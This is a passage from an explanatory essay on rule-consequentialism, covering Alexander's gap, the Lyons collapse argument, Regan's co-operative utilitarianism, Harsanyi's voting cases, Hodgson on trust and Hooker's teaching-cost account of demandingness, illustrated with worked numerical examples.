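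A presumption in favour of the rule could help Dana a good deal. Suppose she breaks the rule only when the reasons seem overwhelming, and this lowers her chance of spotting a true exception from 0.8 to 0.4 and her false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01. With the same gains and losses as before, she gains 0.20 units per case and loses 0.095, so she does better than she would by following the strict rule. A presumption is worth having if it prevents enough false alarms to make up for the true exceptions it causes people to miss.

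But a presumptive rule does not close the gap. Alexander imagines a rule that people may break only if the reasons to break it outweigh the reasons to obey by more than some weight *w*. If *w* is 5 units and a breach would do 3 units more good than obedience, the rule requires Iris to obey although she has better reason not to. Reducing *w* narrows the gap but also makes the rule less valuable as a rule. Someone who takes that value into account will then have less reason to obey, and will break the presumptive rule more often than an absolute one.

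We could instead write the exception into the rule: "Follow this rule unless the reasons for following it, including the value of having such a rule, are outweighed." This rule never requires an agent to do anything she has better reason not to do, but it does not protect Dana from her own mistakes. She will think that the reasons for the rule are outweighed in the same 95 ordinary cases, so she will do just as badly as she would with no rule. Alexander therefore concludes that such a rule would have almost no value and would collapse into case-by-case judgement. Rule-sensitive particularism may be the rational way to respond to rules, but only if somebody else has written the rules in a different form.

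A more devious option is for the legislature to announce a strict rule to the public while officials privately follow a more lenient one. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen named this *acoustic separation*. Dana obeys because she thinks that every breach will be punished, while Iris's superior quietly excuses Iris. Alexander groups this with self-deception and myths about the law's authority, which would incline people to obey more than they have reason to. All of these would change behaviour without removing the conflict of reasons. A policy of leniency would also be hard to keep secret, because Iris would know that she had escaped punishment and other officers would soon notice that she was still at work.

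A penalty can change what an agent has reason to do. If bugging a suspect would do 10 units of good but the punishment would do Iris 12 units of harm, she may have reason to obey the rule. Schauer's example of a penalty for every breach is the exclusionary rule, under which American courts exclude illegally obtained evidence even if seizing it turned out to be best. But Sherwin (2016) notes in *The Importance of 'The Gap'* that the threat is credible only if officials are willing to punish breaches that may have been justified. The gap then reappears in the officials' decisions. Automatic penalties would stop officials' sympathy from affecting individual cases, but somebody would still have to keep the system running after seeing whom it punished.

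Schauer thinks it would be more workable to excuse justified breaches and punish mistaken ones very severely. Suppose a justified breach does 10 units of good, while a mistaken one does 10 units of harm and brings Iris a punishment of 90 units. If she gives the harm and her punishment equal weight, she will break the rule only when she is more than about 91 per cent sure that she is right. Without the punishment, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Schauer's approach should deter most of Dana's false alarms and avoid the embarrassment of punishing someone for a good deed.

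Alexander compares the proposal to the "lesser evils" defence in the American Model Penal Code, which can excuse people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Schauer would allow the defence even where the legislature clearly meant to exclude it. Alexander objects that too many people might break the rule in the mistaken belief that officials would vindicate them, and that officials would be reluctant to punish honest mistakes harshly. The proposal may also deter people who are fairly sure, though not certain, that they have found an exception. With these numbers, an officer who is 80 per cent sure that she is right would do 6 units of good on average by breaking the rule, but the threat of punishment would stop her.

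### Why trust the people who make the rules?

People who are too fallible to judge particular cases may also be too fallible to write good rules. Alexander replies that rule-makers may have more expertise than the people who apply the rules, or may decide in better conditions. A legislature can take months over a surveillance law, while an officer may have only ten minutes to decide and may strongly dislike the suspect.

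Another reason the rule-maker's task may be easier is that the legislature needs only rough estimates of the five quantities in the error condition to choose between a strict rule and case-by-case judgement. It doesn't need to know which cases are the exceptions. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and a legislature might similarly know that about 5 per cent of unauthorised bugs would do good.

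The estimates can still be wrong, and an error in the rule affects everyone who follows it. If the true share of exceptions were 15 per cent, even Dana would do better without the strict rule, gaining 1.20 units per case and losing 0.85. Her break-even share is one in nine. A rule that was right when the legislature passed it can therefore become wrong as circumstances change. Schauer observes, in a passage from *Playing by the Rules* that Alces quotes, that entrenched generalisations help us deal with a future that resembles the past but hinder us when it doesn't. They also make other ways of thinking about a case less accessible. This suggests that people who have followed a rule for years may become worse at noticing its exceptions, even as exceptions become more common.

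Some rule-makers are also better placed than others to make good rules. Schauer has criticised common-law judges' practice of making rules while deciding particular disputes, because of the biases involved. Sherwin replies that the traditional practices of consulting precedents and looking for analogies give judges a broader view and help them assess a proposed rule's consequences. A judge who has read fifty earlier disputes has some basis for estimating how often an exception would be justified. Schauer concludes that who should have the power to revise rules depends on the institution, the country and the period, so the question can't be settled without evidence of how often the officials concerned make mistakes.

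Schauer thinks strict rules also serve to divide power. The American constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might be right that thirty-five would now serve the rule's purpose better, but most people would still deny that Congress may simply apply the higher limit. The decision belongs to someone else, however reliable Congress's judgement is. A rule-consequentialist can agree, but only if dividing power in this way does more good in the long run.

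### Whether the gap remains

The gap might close if the law itself gave people a moral reason to obey. Alexander, drawing on the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, rejects that idea. Hurd argued in 1991 that an objectionable law may carry no more moral weight when a democracy enacts it than when a dictator imposes it. Promising to obey the law does not seem to help either. Alexander points out that you can't acquire an obligation to steal a dime by promising to steal it, however many people you promise. Even if the law did give us some reason to obey, the gap would remain wherever we had a stronger reason to disobey. Hurd is more hopeful in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"* (2018), which still describes the gap as paradoxical but offers grounds for thinking it might be closed.

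Sherwin, who wrote a book about rules with Alexander, thinks the gap remains. In a 2016 article, she examines the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which she considers the most promising way around it. Bratman holds that it can be rational to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, if the habit of doing so serves the agent's long-term interests. Iris could decide in January always to follow the surveillance rule, and then follow it in June without asking whether this case is an exception. If she never considers the question, she never believes she ought to break the rule, so she never acts against her own judgement.

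Sherwin objects that this may require Iris to ignore her evidence. She recalls the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea, where it sinks. We can't expect people to think through everything they notice, and the shipowner had no duty to form a view about how many of his sailors wore blue hats. But when Iris comes across evidence that this case is an exception, Sherwin thinks she should refine her general belief in the rule and believe that she will do best by following it except in this case. It may be practical for her to press on without thinking, but it is not a rational way to form beliefs. Sherwin adds that if Iris never reflects on particular cases, she has no obvious basis for trusting her habit of obeying the rule.

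Part of this objection seems too strong. Iris could review her cases at the end of each year to find out whether the habit was serving her well, without reopening the question during an investigation. More importantly, an agent's evidence includes her own record. Dana is right about only 30 per cent of the exceptions she thinks she has found. If she knows this, it is rational for her to conclude that she is probably mistaken when she seems to have found another, and she can follow the rule without ignoring any evidence. Breaking the rule would still have been better in 40 cases, but she cannot tell them from the other 95.

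Iris, by contrast, is right about 40 of her 59 suspected exceptions, or 68 per cent, so even allowing for her errors she has reason to break a rule that the legislature has reason to impose on her. Alexander's gap is hardest to avoid for people like her. In practice, though, an officer has to know whether she is more like Dana or Iris, and Schauer notes that people may underestimate how often they are wrong. If Dana thinks her false-alarm rate is 0.02, she will do the same calculation as Iris and break the rule with equal confidence.

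## Adding exceptions until the rules match the objective

If a legislature knew which kinds of unauthorised bugging do good, it could write them into its rule as exceptions. Alexander's all-purpose exception, which applies whenever the reasons for a rule are outweighed, gave Dana no protection because she had to judge for herself when it applied. An exception for suspects who have threatened to set off a bomb within the hour would be easier to apply. The legislature could add it, look for the next kind of case in which the rule does worse, and add an exception for that too. Ruth's community could treat promises the same way. But it is hard to see where they should stop adding exceptions, and some philosophers have argued that if they never stop, rule-consequentialism turns into act-consequentialism.

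### The collapse argument

The philosopher David Lyons made the best-known case for this in 1965, and J. J. C. Smart restates it briefly in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973). Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Suppose the best code contains a rule R, and that in some circumstances C, breaking R would have better consequences than following it.
2. We can write a new rule: "Follow R except in C, and in C do whatever would be best."
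3. If everyone complies with the new rule, things go better in C and just as well everywhere else.
4. So the code containing R was not the best code after all.
5. The same is true of any rule that ever requires a worse act, so the best code requires exactly what act-consequentialism requires.

In Ruth's case, adding ten exceptions to the rule would gain the 20 units she missed by always keeping her word. The amended rule would then require the same 100 acts as act-consequentialism. Philosophers call two principles *extensionally equivalent* if they always require the same acts.

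Lyons was especially interested in cases where the harm depends on how many people do the same thing. A lawn can survive a few people walking across it but not hundreds, so "keep off the grass" seems too strict and "walk where you like" too lax. Lyons pointed out that crossing a lawn after many people have crossed it is a different act from crossing it when hardly anyone has. A rule can therefore allow the early crossings and forbid the later ones, as an act-consequentialist would.

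Smart thinks the argument goes further. Nobody can foresee every situation in which a rule might do harm, so no list of exceptions is sure to be complete. The only rule we can rely on to match act-consequentialism is "maximize probable benefit", so an adequate code would contain only that rule. This conclusion suited Smart, who had accused rule-utilitarians of rule worship, but Lyons rejected utilitarianism altogether.

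Act-consequentialists can use the argument to pose a dilemma, which *Doing Our “Best”?* (Hayward 2023) traces to Lyons. If a theory about rules gives the same advice as act-consequentialism, the two only appear to differ. If it gives different advice, it sometimes tells people to make things worse for the sake of a rule.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that rules should be judged only by the consequences of compliance, which leaves out what people feel and expect once they have accepted a rule. The second is that exceptions have no downside, although each one takes some effort to teach and remember. The third is that everyone complies perfectly, so that Dana breaks the surveillance rule in the 50 cases where she should and in none of the other 950. Hooker's version of rule-consequentialism rejects all three assumptions, so it doesn't collapse in this way, but the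 argument fails even if we grant them.

### Whiff and Poof

Allan Gibbard found the problem in 1965, and Regan (1980) made it the central problem of *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Regan imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who can each push their own button or leave it alone. Neither can influence what the other does. The table shows how much good each combination produces.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
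|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If Whiff and Poof both push, neither could have done better, because changing either person's act would reduce the total from 10 to 0. If neither pushes, the total is 6, and either of them would have reduced it to 0 by pushing alone. Both have therefore still done what act-consequentialism requires, even though together they have produced 4 units less than if both had followed the rule "push".

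This shows where the collapse argument goes wrong. If both people follow the rule "never push", neither can improve on 6 by breaking it, so there are no exceptions to add. The rule already requires each person to do what act-consequentialism requires, but it is not the best rule.

Regan proves that whenever a group does the best it can, each member is doing what act-consequentialism requires. If one member could have improved the result by acting differently, the group could have improved it too, so it wasn't doing its best. So if everyone complies with the best code, everyone satisfies act-consequentialism, as long as we assess codes by the results of everyone complying with them. But everyone can satisfy act-consequentialism without achieving the results of the best code.

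Heiner's case for rules depended on people making mistakes, so better judges might need fewer rules. Whiff and Poof haven't made any mistakes about their own choices. Each could know exactly what the other would do, respond as well as possible, and still end up with 6.

This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people with different aims both lose by each pursuing their own. Regan uses an example with two people, Charlotte and Emily, to refute the argument that act-consequentialists would ruin every lawn because each would reason that one more crossing does no harm. The untouched lawn is worth 10 units, and each crossing saves 4 units of trouble. One crossing does 3 units of damage, and a second destroys the remaining 7. The total is therefore 10 if nobody crosses, 11 if one person does and 8 if both do. If both cross, both have done wrong by act-consequentialist standards, because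 either could have raised the total to 11 by walking round.

But that doesn't help them decide who should cross if neither can see the other. Smart recognised that cases like this, where each person must plan without knowing what the others will do, need different treatment from Lyons's other examples. His solution was for each person to choose at random, using whatever probability it would be best for everyone to use. Charlotte and Emily should then each cross with a probability of one in four, for an expected total of 10.25. This is slightly better than a rule against crossing but worse than a rule that lets only Emily cross. Regan finds Smart's suggestion attractive but denies that it is really act-utilitarian. It does look much more like choosing a rule, since each person has to ask what it would be best for both to do.

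### Whether sensible people would get it right

Many people feel that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. J. L. Mackie argued that two rational, well-informed people who want the same thing will choose the actions that produce the highest total, just as if they had agreed on them. Regan accepts that they should both push, but points out that Mackie never mentions the act-utilitarian principle in his argument. Under that principle, Whiff should do whatever is best given what Poof does, so if Poof isn't pushing, Whiff shouldn't push either.

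Whiff and Poof could each assume that the other is as likely to push as not, but Regan shows that this method works here only because of the numbers. On that assumption, pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has one of 3, so both should push. Whiff should push as long as the chance that Poof will is above 37.5 per cent. But suppose that Whiff's pushing alone would produce 5 units instead of 0. If both assume equal chances, Whiff pushes, expecting 7.5 rather than 3, while Poof doesn't, expecting 5.5 rather than 5. They end up with 5, which is less than if both had pushed or neither had.

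Assigning equal chances to what others will do is an even worse guide when success depends on many people. In Hayward's example, a group of young altruists could win a valuable political reform if enough of them campaigned, but each concludes that they would do more good by earning money and giving it to charity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people could win a reform worth 100 units of good if all ten campaigned, and that each could do 1 unit of good by donating instead. If each thinks every other person is 50 per cent likely to campaign, the chance that all nine others will is 1 in 512. Campaigning then has an expected value of about 0.2 units, so all ten donate and produce 10 units instead of 100.

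Another hope is that somebody will set an example. Regan discusses a case from Gerald Barnes, adding numbers to make it precise. A dictator rules 1,000 people and would fall if 500 of them rose up together, but would execute any smaller group of rebels. The secret police catch anyone who tries to organise a revolt. If nobody rebels, each person has done what act-consequentialism requires, because a lone rebel would die without achieving anything. Jan Narveson replied that someone should start the revolt by running through the streets with a gun. That would be right only if one person's example moved 499 others to join in, and their being act-utilitarians doesn't guarantee that it would, since they might all reasonably think the person was mad.

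### Harsanyi's voters

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended rule-utilitarianism, thought that problems of this kind gave it a practical advantage. Harsanyi's *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977) uses three voting situations to argue that rule-utilitarianism and act-utilitarianism differ even if we ignore the effects of rules on trust and incentives. In an example from a 1980 paper, 1,000 voters all favour a very desirable measure, which will pass only if every one of them votes. Voting takes a little time and trouble, and nobody can find out what the others are doing. Harsanyi claimed that an act-utilitarian would vote only if reasonably sure that the other 999 would. A single doubter would therefore defeat the measure, whereas rule-utilitarians would all vote.

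The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* calculates how sure a voter would need to be that everyone else will vote. Suppose that each person loses 1 unit by voting and the measure is worth 2,000. If the other 999 people vote, one more vote gains a net 1,999 units, and otherwise it loses 1 unit. An act-utilitarian should therefore vote if there is at least a 1 in 2,000 chance that everybody else will, which is far less than being reasonably sure.

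This is still more demanding than it sounds. If the other 999 voters decide independently, each must be at least 99.24 per cent likely to vote for there to be a 1 in 2,000 chance that they all will. And if people expect nobody else to vote, each of them is right to stay at home, although they lose the 1,000 units they would have gained if everyone had voted.

A reader's comment on the post describes a third possibility, in which each person votes with a probability of 99.24 per cent. Voting and staying at home are then equally good for everyone, so nobody has a reason to change. The measure passes about once in 2,000 attempts, and the group loses about 991 units on average, which is much worse than if nobody had voted. Oddly, turnout in this situation is lower if the measure is more valuable, falling to 99.01 per cent for a measure worth 20,000 units. The balance is fragile because if people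 were even slightly more likely to vote, everyone would have a reason to.

Rule-followers could also lose by voting. *Consequentialism and voting* notes that if something will probably keep at least one person at home, a group that never votes does better in the long run than one that always tries to. Suppose each of 1,000 voters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling ill on the day. The chance that all of them vote is about 37 per cent. On average, the group gains 735 units from the measure and loses 999 by voting, a net loss of 264. The best rule would be for everyone to stay at home. But if act-utilitarians were already in the habit of voting, each should carry on, because each person's vote has an expected value of about 735 units when all the others try to vote.

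Harsanyi overstated how easily doubt would stop act-utilitarians from voting, but he was right that choosing a policy for the whole group can give a different answer from choosing each person's act separately. The group does better by comparing the outcomes of all its members voting and none of them voting.

### Hodgson on trust

In 1967 D. H. Hodgson made a much stronger claim, that act-utilitarians could not use promises or even speech. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out the beginning of the argument. Telling the truth and keeping promises are valuable because people expect them. But in a society of perfect act-utilitarians, people would do these things only when doing so had the best consequences.

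Suppose that two such people agree to meet at the tennis courts. Going does good only if the other person goes too, so each has a reason to go only if they expect the other to. Each knows that the other will ignore the agreement itself and consider only the consequences, which depend on what they expect each other to do. Hodgson concluded that neither could ever come to expect the other to go, so the agreement would be useless. Telling someone the time would be similarly useless, since the information helps only if the listener believes it.

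Peter Singer replied in 1972 that a very slight reason to expect the truth would be enough. A listener may have no particular reason to think a remark true or false, but taking it at face value is slightly easier. The speaker knows this, which gives him a slight reason to tell the truth, and she knows that he knows it. Each step strengthens the expectation of truthfulness until both can rely on it.

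Regan objects that it would be easiest to ignore what others say. In a world without a habit of communicating, people would have no reason to treat a stranger's noises as statements that might be true or false. Past experience could also outweigh an agreement. If Whiff and Poof both left their buttons alone yesterday and agree today to push, each has a reason to expect the other to push and a reason to expect the other not to. Singer's spiral would strengthen both expectations, and we can't say in advance which would end up stronger.

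David Lewis also replied to Hodgson in 1972. Hodgson had said that trust among act-utilitarians was impossible, so Lewis needed only to describe a society in which it exists and everyone does the best they can. If people already expect one another to tell the truth, telling the truth usually has the best consequences, and doing so confirms the expectation. Lewis added that a community of consistent liars would communicate just as well, because we could treat them as speaking a language in which every sentence meant the opposite of what it means in English.

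The philosopher Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Lewis's example begs the question by assuming the expectations whose possibility Hodgson had challenged. To refute Hodgson, Piper argues, Lewis would have to show how act-utilitarians could establish those expectations. Regan thinks that Lewis's kind of reply does refute Hodgson but doesn't show that trust must develop. If agreements are worthless in some society, one person who keeps them will hardly change that, so everyone can satisfy act-utilitarianism even if the practice of keeping agreements never begins.

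Regan's view seems right, and it makes Hodgson's argument much less alarming in practice. People who became act-consequentialists tomorrow would already have a language and a lifetime's experience of kept promises, so they would usually do best by continuing to be honest. Regan objects that an adequate moral theory should guarantee useful practices instead of relying on a "happy accident". That is a fair complaint about the theory, but someone choosing rules for an actual community can take advantage of the accident. Even if Hodgson were entirely right, according to the MIT handout, he would have shown only that we shouldn't always live by act-utilitarianism, not that it is false.

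### When Poof will not push

So far both people have been willing to do what the best code requires. But if Poof has never accepted any code and certainly won't push, the rule "push" still requires Whiff to push, which would produce 0 units. Act-consequentialism requires Whiff not to push, which would produce 6.

Contrary to the collapse argument, adding an exception doesn't prevent such disagreements if we assess the rule by imagining that everyone complies. An exception for people who won't push would then never apply, so the rule would produce 10 with or without it. Exceptions to pacifism had the same problem in Parfit's example.

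Podgorski considers three ways to choose between tied rules. If we require an act only when all the tied rules require it, we will often have no guidance, because the rules will often conflict. If we prefer the rule closest to conventional morality, as Hooker does, the rule we choose could be terrible, because a society's conventions might call for massacres in response to a single act of violence. If we choose whichever tied rule would be best to follow in the actual circumstances, we will do as act-consequentialism says whenever anyone fails to comply, which is always the case in real life. Hooker relies mainly on testing codes at a lower acceptance rate instead.

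We might instead add the exception to the rule: "Push, unless the other person isn't going to." This gives Whiff the right advice about Poof. But if neither pushes, both have followed the rule, because the other wasn't going to push, and they are back to 6 when they could have had 10. Regan thinks the standard forms of rule-utilitarianism fail for this reason. By giving each individual good advice about other people's actual behaviour, they lose the guarantee that the group will do well.

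### Regan's co-operators

Regan wants a theory that is *adaptable*, meaning that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best results they can together, given what everyone else does. Act-consequentialism guarantees this for one person but not for two. The rule "push" guarantees it when both people follow it, but not when Whiff follows it alone.

No theory that only tells people which act to do can be adaptable, and the button case helps explain why. Suppose that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. At least one of them must be violating any adaptable theory, because otherwise they could both satisfy it and still get only 6. Suppose Whiff is. The violation can't be Whiff's failure to push, since pushing alone would have produced nothing, so it must lie in how Whiff decided.

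So Regan's own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, requires people to decide in a particular way. Each person first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences. They then do their part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, the best plan is for both to push the button. If Poof isn't willing, Whiff is a group of one and should not push it, as the blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains.

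This preserves the act-consequentialists' main point, that nobody should follow a generally useful rule when other people's behaviour has made it useless, and the rule-consequentialists' main point, that people should sometimes ask what would be best for all of them to do. But it doesn't rule out everything Hooker wants to rule out. If Ruth's co-operators could do slightly more good by secretly breaking a promise, the best plan would be to break it. If five surgeons could safely take a patient's organs, the fact that they were acting as a group would not protect him.

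The theory also seems circular, because I am a co-operator only if I have correctly identified the other co-operators, and they are co-operators only if they have correctly identified me. Regan spends two chapters and an appendix solving this problem with a procedure in which people list their apparent partners, check one another for errors and repeat the process until they can safely act. His proof counts the consequences of the acts they choose but not any other effects of using the procedure, such as the time it takes, an omission he admits slightly weakens the case for his theory. The omission hardly matters for two people with buttons, but a thousand voters who couldn't communicate would never complete the checks.

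Hayward raises a related difficulty for anyone who asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" The first question is a good one to ask only if enough other people are asking it, and a would-be campaigner can't make them. Hayward concludes that both kinds of reasoning are legitimate and that neither can replace the other. A social norm can lead both to the same answer by making people co-operate by default, without working out each time whether the others will. If Poof pushes out of habit and Whiff knows it, pushing is both the best thing for the two of them to do together and the best thing for Whiff to do individually.

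## Counting the cost of teaching and holding the rules

The collapse argument assumes that adding exceptions imposes no burden, but Richard Brandt and Hooker count the burden of teaching, remembering and living with each one. They therefore think the best code is much simpler than one that lists every exception.

### What goes into the sum

Hooker, like Brandt in later work, judges a code by what happens when people accept it, because acceptance has effects that compliance does not. For example, acceptance lets Paul plan his Saturday around Ruth's promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Shelly Kagan's suggestion that merely thinking about a set of rules might also reassure people and so make them happier.

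Most of a code's value still comes from what people do when they follow it, but Hooker also counts several other good and bad effects. One is assurance, which saves people from taking precautions like Paul's paid helper. Another is a rule's effect on the person who holds it. A rule against taking a special interest in your own children would distress many parents before they had done anything to comply. Some could obey it only by suppressing their affection, which would be bad for the children too.

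Hooker also counts the costs of teaching and learning rules. The main cost is shaping children's motives, since a child who can recite "don't lie" may still lie. Costs rise with the number of rules, their complexity, and how far they conflict with natural inclination. Complicated rules are mainly hard to remember, whereas demanding ones are easy to remember but hard to want to follow. Teaching also has benefits. Some teachers enjoy it, and children who learn self-control and sensitivity to other people's feelings usually have better lives.

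The blog post *Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (2022) argues that counting the effects of accepting a rule leads to absurd results, because a rule can be good to accept without being good to act on. If a demon would torture everyone unless we came to approve of torturing puppies, the code with the best consequences would be one that approves of it. Rule-consequentialism judges acts by that code, so it would approve of torturing puppies even though the demon cares only about our attitude and the torture itself would achieve nothing.

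Rule-consequentialists could avoid this by counting only the value of the acts that a rule leads to. The post calls this ad hoc, and it would also leave out some of the reassurance that led Brandt and Hooker to count acceptance. A reader of the post suggests that the connection between accepting a good rule and acting well need only hold as a matter of fact. That seems a fair answer if the rules are for people who are not threatened by demons. But Transplant contains a milder version of the same problem, since a secret operation would leave patients' trust in surgeons intact.

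### Why exceptions stop multiplying

A person has to learn an exception only once but may use it many times. If it applies *k* times in her life and gains *g* units each time, it is worth adding to the code only if

*k* · *g* > *t* + *a*

where *t* is the cost of teaching it to her and *a* is the cost to other people of being less sure what she will do.

Suppose that for a typical exception to the rule about promises, *t* is 3 units and *a* is 2. An exception for food banks that lose two volunteers on a Friday night might apply once in Ruth's life and gain 2 units, so adding it would produce a net loss of 3. An exception for taking an injured person to hospital might apply only once but gain 50. An exception for days when the promiser is ill might gain only 2 units each time but apply ten times. The best code would include the exceptions for injury and illness but not the one for food banks.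 It would therefore cover emergencies and common situations, but still give the wrong answer in a great many situations that are rare and not very important.

Ruth would gain 20 units from breaking the right ten promises, but if each needed its own exception, teaching the ten exceptions would mean a loss of 50 units. A single exception for any promise that it would be slightly better to break would be far easier to teach, but it would make every promise less reliable. In the earlier example, this loss of trust took away half a unit for each of her 100 promises, again a total of 50 units. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ideal Code, Real World*, Hooker's main book on the theory, quotes Hooker asking how much confidence we would have in people who accepted "such highly qualified rules".

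The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares two whole codes in the same way. Code A is fairly simple and undemanding, while Code B is more complicated and demanding. Once people have accepted them, B does 5 units more good than A, but teaching B sacrifices 6 more units of good than teaching A.

| | Value once accepted | Cost of teaching | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | *n* | 1 | *n* − 1 |
| Code B | *n* + 5 | 7 | *n* − 2 |

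Code A therefore wins by 1 unit. This result depends on the community having to teach its code to every generation. If it had to teach the code only once, B would be 4 units ahead by the end of the second generation, having produced 10 more units of good for an extra teaching cost of 6. But as Hooker and Fletcher point out, each generation of infants is born about as selfish as the last, so each must be taught. Over ten generations, a community that teaches A saves 60 units on teaching and loses 50 units of good that people would have done under B.

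People taught Code A give up those 50 units permanently, because the comparison comes out the same way in every generation. The reason for teaching A may also mean little to the adults who hold it. Suppose a woman who grew up with Code A works out for herself that Code B would have her do something better this afternoon. Nobody has to teach her this, but rule-consequentialism still judges her by A. An earlier revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that the simpler code will sometimes lead people to do less good than they could, and claims only that its general acceptance has the higher expected value in the long run. Judging people by the simpler code even in such cases keeps the theory from collapsing into act-consequentialism, but it also keeps producing divergence cases.

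### Where the counting starts

How hard a code is to teach depends on what people already believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives two reasons not to measure this difficulty from a society's current morality. First, if people have grown up believing that women should be subservient to men, counting the difficulty of changing their minds would give weight to unjustified sexist rules. Second, right and wrong would vary from place to place. Suppose a non-racist code would do 6 units more good than a racist one, but introducing it would sacrifice 2 units of good in Michigan in the 1960s and 9 in Mississippi. The non-racist code would then be the best one in Michigan but not in Mississippi, only because racism was more firmly established there.

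This is why Hooker's test considers new generations, meaning children who have not yet learned any morality. They start out caring mostly about themselves and a few other people, and each rule takes some effort to learn. Teachers may start very young children on simpler, less demanding rules, but the theory assesses the more elaborate rules people have learned by the end of their moral education.

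Several philosophers, including Leonard Kahn, think that rule-consequentialists should instead accept some variation between societies. This view has some merit if the aim is to decide what to teach actual people. A head teacher in Mississippi in 1964 would have had to deal with the pupils' existing beliefs, even if an ideal calculation left them out. Hooker can reply that those beliefs affected how quickly the teacher could have taught the better code, and that racist acts were wrong in the meantime.

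If nobody has accepted the code yet, it is also unclear who would teach it to the children. An earlier revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry credits this objection to John Andrews, Robert Ehman and Andrew Moore. If the teachers already hold the best code, we need to know how they came to hold it. If they hold some other code, the conflict between the two will make teaching harder and bring back the costs that Hooker wanted to exclude.

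One possible reply is that a community bears this cost only once, whereas the costs in the table recur. If converting the first teachers costs 100 units and the new code is better than the old one by 1 unit per generation, the gains will equal the cost of conversion after 100 generations. So over a long enough future, the starting point should not affect which code is best. We could also assume that the teachers already hold the code, much as we can ask which of two languages is easier to learn from native speakers without asking how the first speakers learned them. This assumption lets us compare codes fairly, but it doesn't help us work out how to move from one to another.

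Considering every new generation creates its own difficulty, which Hooker and Fletcher trace to Arneson (2005). The test then includes people who may live after genetic engineering or some other invention has made moral training much easier. Suppose that in ten generations such an invention reduces the cost of teaching Code B from 7 units to 2. Code A is better by 1 unit per generation for the first ten generations, and B is better by 4 per generation for the next ten, so B is better by 30 units over all twenty. People alive today would then be acting wrongly whenever they fell short of B's demands, because their distant descendants would find B easy to learn.

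Hooker accepted that the theory needed changing. Woollard (2022) quotes the revised version in full in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*. The revision leaves out generations born after any development that "significantly reduces the costs of internalising more complex or demanding codes". This deals with a sudden breakthrough but perhaps not with slow progress. If slightly better schools reduced the cost of teaching B by 0.2 units in each generation, the cost would fall to 5.8 after six generations, and B would be ahead from then on. No single development would be significant enough to exclude anyone, and over a long enough future B would come out ahead overall. The qualification also seems designed to remove one counterexample, though it is reasonable to want a code suited to people like ourselves.

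### Whether the costs limit what morality demands

Act-consequentialism seems to require people with ordinary incomes to keep giving money away until giving more would hurt them more than it helped anyone else. Hooker avoids this by weighing the burden of teaching a code against its benefits. Because children care far more about themselves than about strangers, each increase in the sacrifice that a code requires is harder to teach than the last, and eventually the extra burden exceeds the extra benefit. The best code would therefore require people to help those in greater need only until their own sacrifices, added up over a whole life, became significant. The sacrifices have to be added up because a gift of £5 is always a trivial loss by itself, so if we judged each gift separately, there would always be a case for one more.

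Tim Mulgan's version of the theory relies on a similar limit. It selects the moral outlook that would be best to try to teach the next generation, and normal human beings can only learn so much. In *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, Sauchelli (2025) doubts that either version succeeds. Mulgan also wants the best outlook to be one that we could justify to people in "broken futures", where, for example, climate change has made food and water scarce. Our present consumption would be hard to justify to them, so the outlook may still demand a lot of us.

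Sauchelli also thinks that demanding moralities may cost less to teach than Hooker and Mulgan suppose. Novice Buddhists learn that there is no enduring self, a belief that may encourage them to care about everyone more equally. Other communities have taught people that they must perform human sacrifices or carry out suicide attacks, and it is unclear that this took much effort beyond starting early. In Hooker's example, teaching B costs 7 units, but B would beat A if it cost less than 6, so a fairly small error in the estimate would reverse the result.

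These examples show that people can learn to believe and do extraordinary things, but they are weaker evidence that people can learn impartial concern for strangers. Many of the atrocities Sauchelli mentions drew on loyalty to one's own group and hostility to others, which probably made people easier to train for them. The Buddhist case is more relevant, though a novice who sincerely denies that she has a self may still put her own family first. Nobody in this debate has measured the cost of teaching a demanding code, so neither side can be very confident.

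Sauchelli questions whether these costs, even if they were high enough, could explain why a demand is excessive. Suppose you spend fifteen minutes counting the blades of grass on your lawn when you could have helped your local community. If this is permissible, it seems odd to say that the reason is how hard it would have been to teach you otherwise. Sauchelli considers counting only difficulties that come from human nature, which the philosopher Edouard Machery defines as the traits people tend to have as a result of evolution. This would make the costs less arbitrary, but some people are naturally violent, and a code should not be preferred merely because it is less demanding for them. A rule-consequentialist can reply that restraining violent people usually does so much good that the difficulty of teaching them hardly matters. This reply fails if two codes are otherwise so closely matched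 that the difficulty decides between them.

Sauchelli concludes that demanding more than we expect may not be a great fault in a theory, particularly when the demands are for the sake of later generations. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that teaching costs do not limit how much the best code can require us to do to reduce the risk of human extinction. It similarly concludes that this need not be a problem, because removing persistent global harms also improves humanity's chances of survival. Hooker already allows that a person may have to make an extreme sacrifice if it is the only way to save a large part of humanity.

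A limit on lifetime sacrifice can also demand too little. Hooker admits that it may seem "counterintuitively mean", and Woollard discusses an example from Robert Noggle. Alice has already given as much as the code requires when she sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. She could save the child and only get her clothes muddy, but the code lets her walk past because she has reached her limit. In a case from Peter Unger, a man about to retire has nearly all his savings in a vintage Bugatti. He can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting it into the car. Most people think he must do so, though few think that everyone must give their life savings to famine relief.

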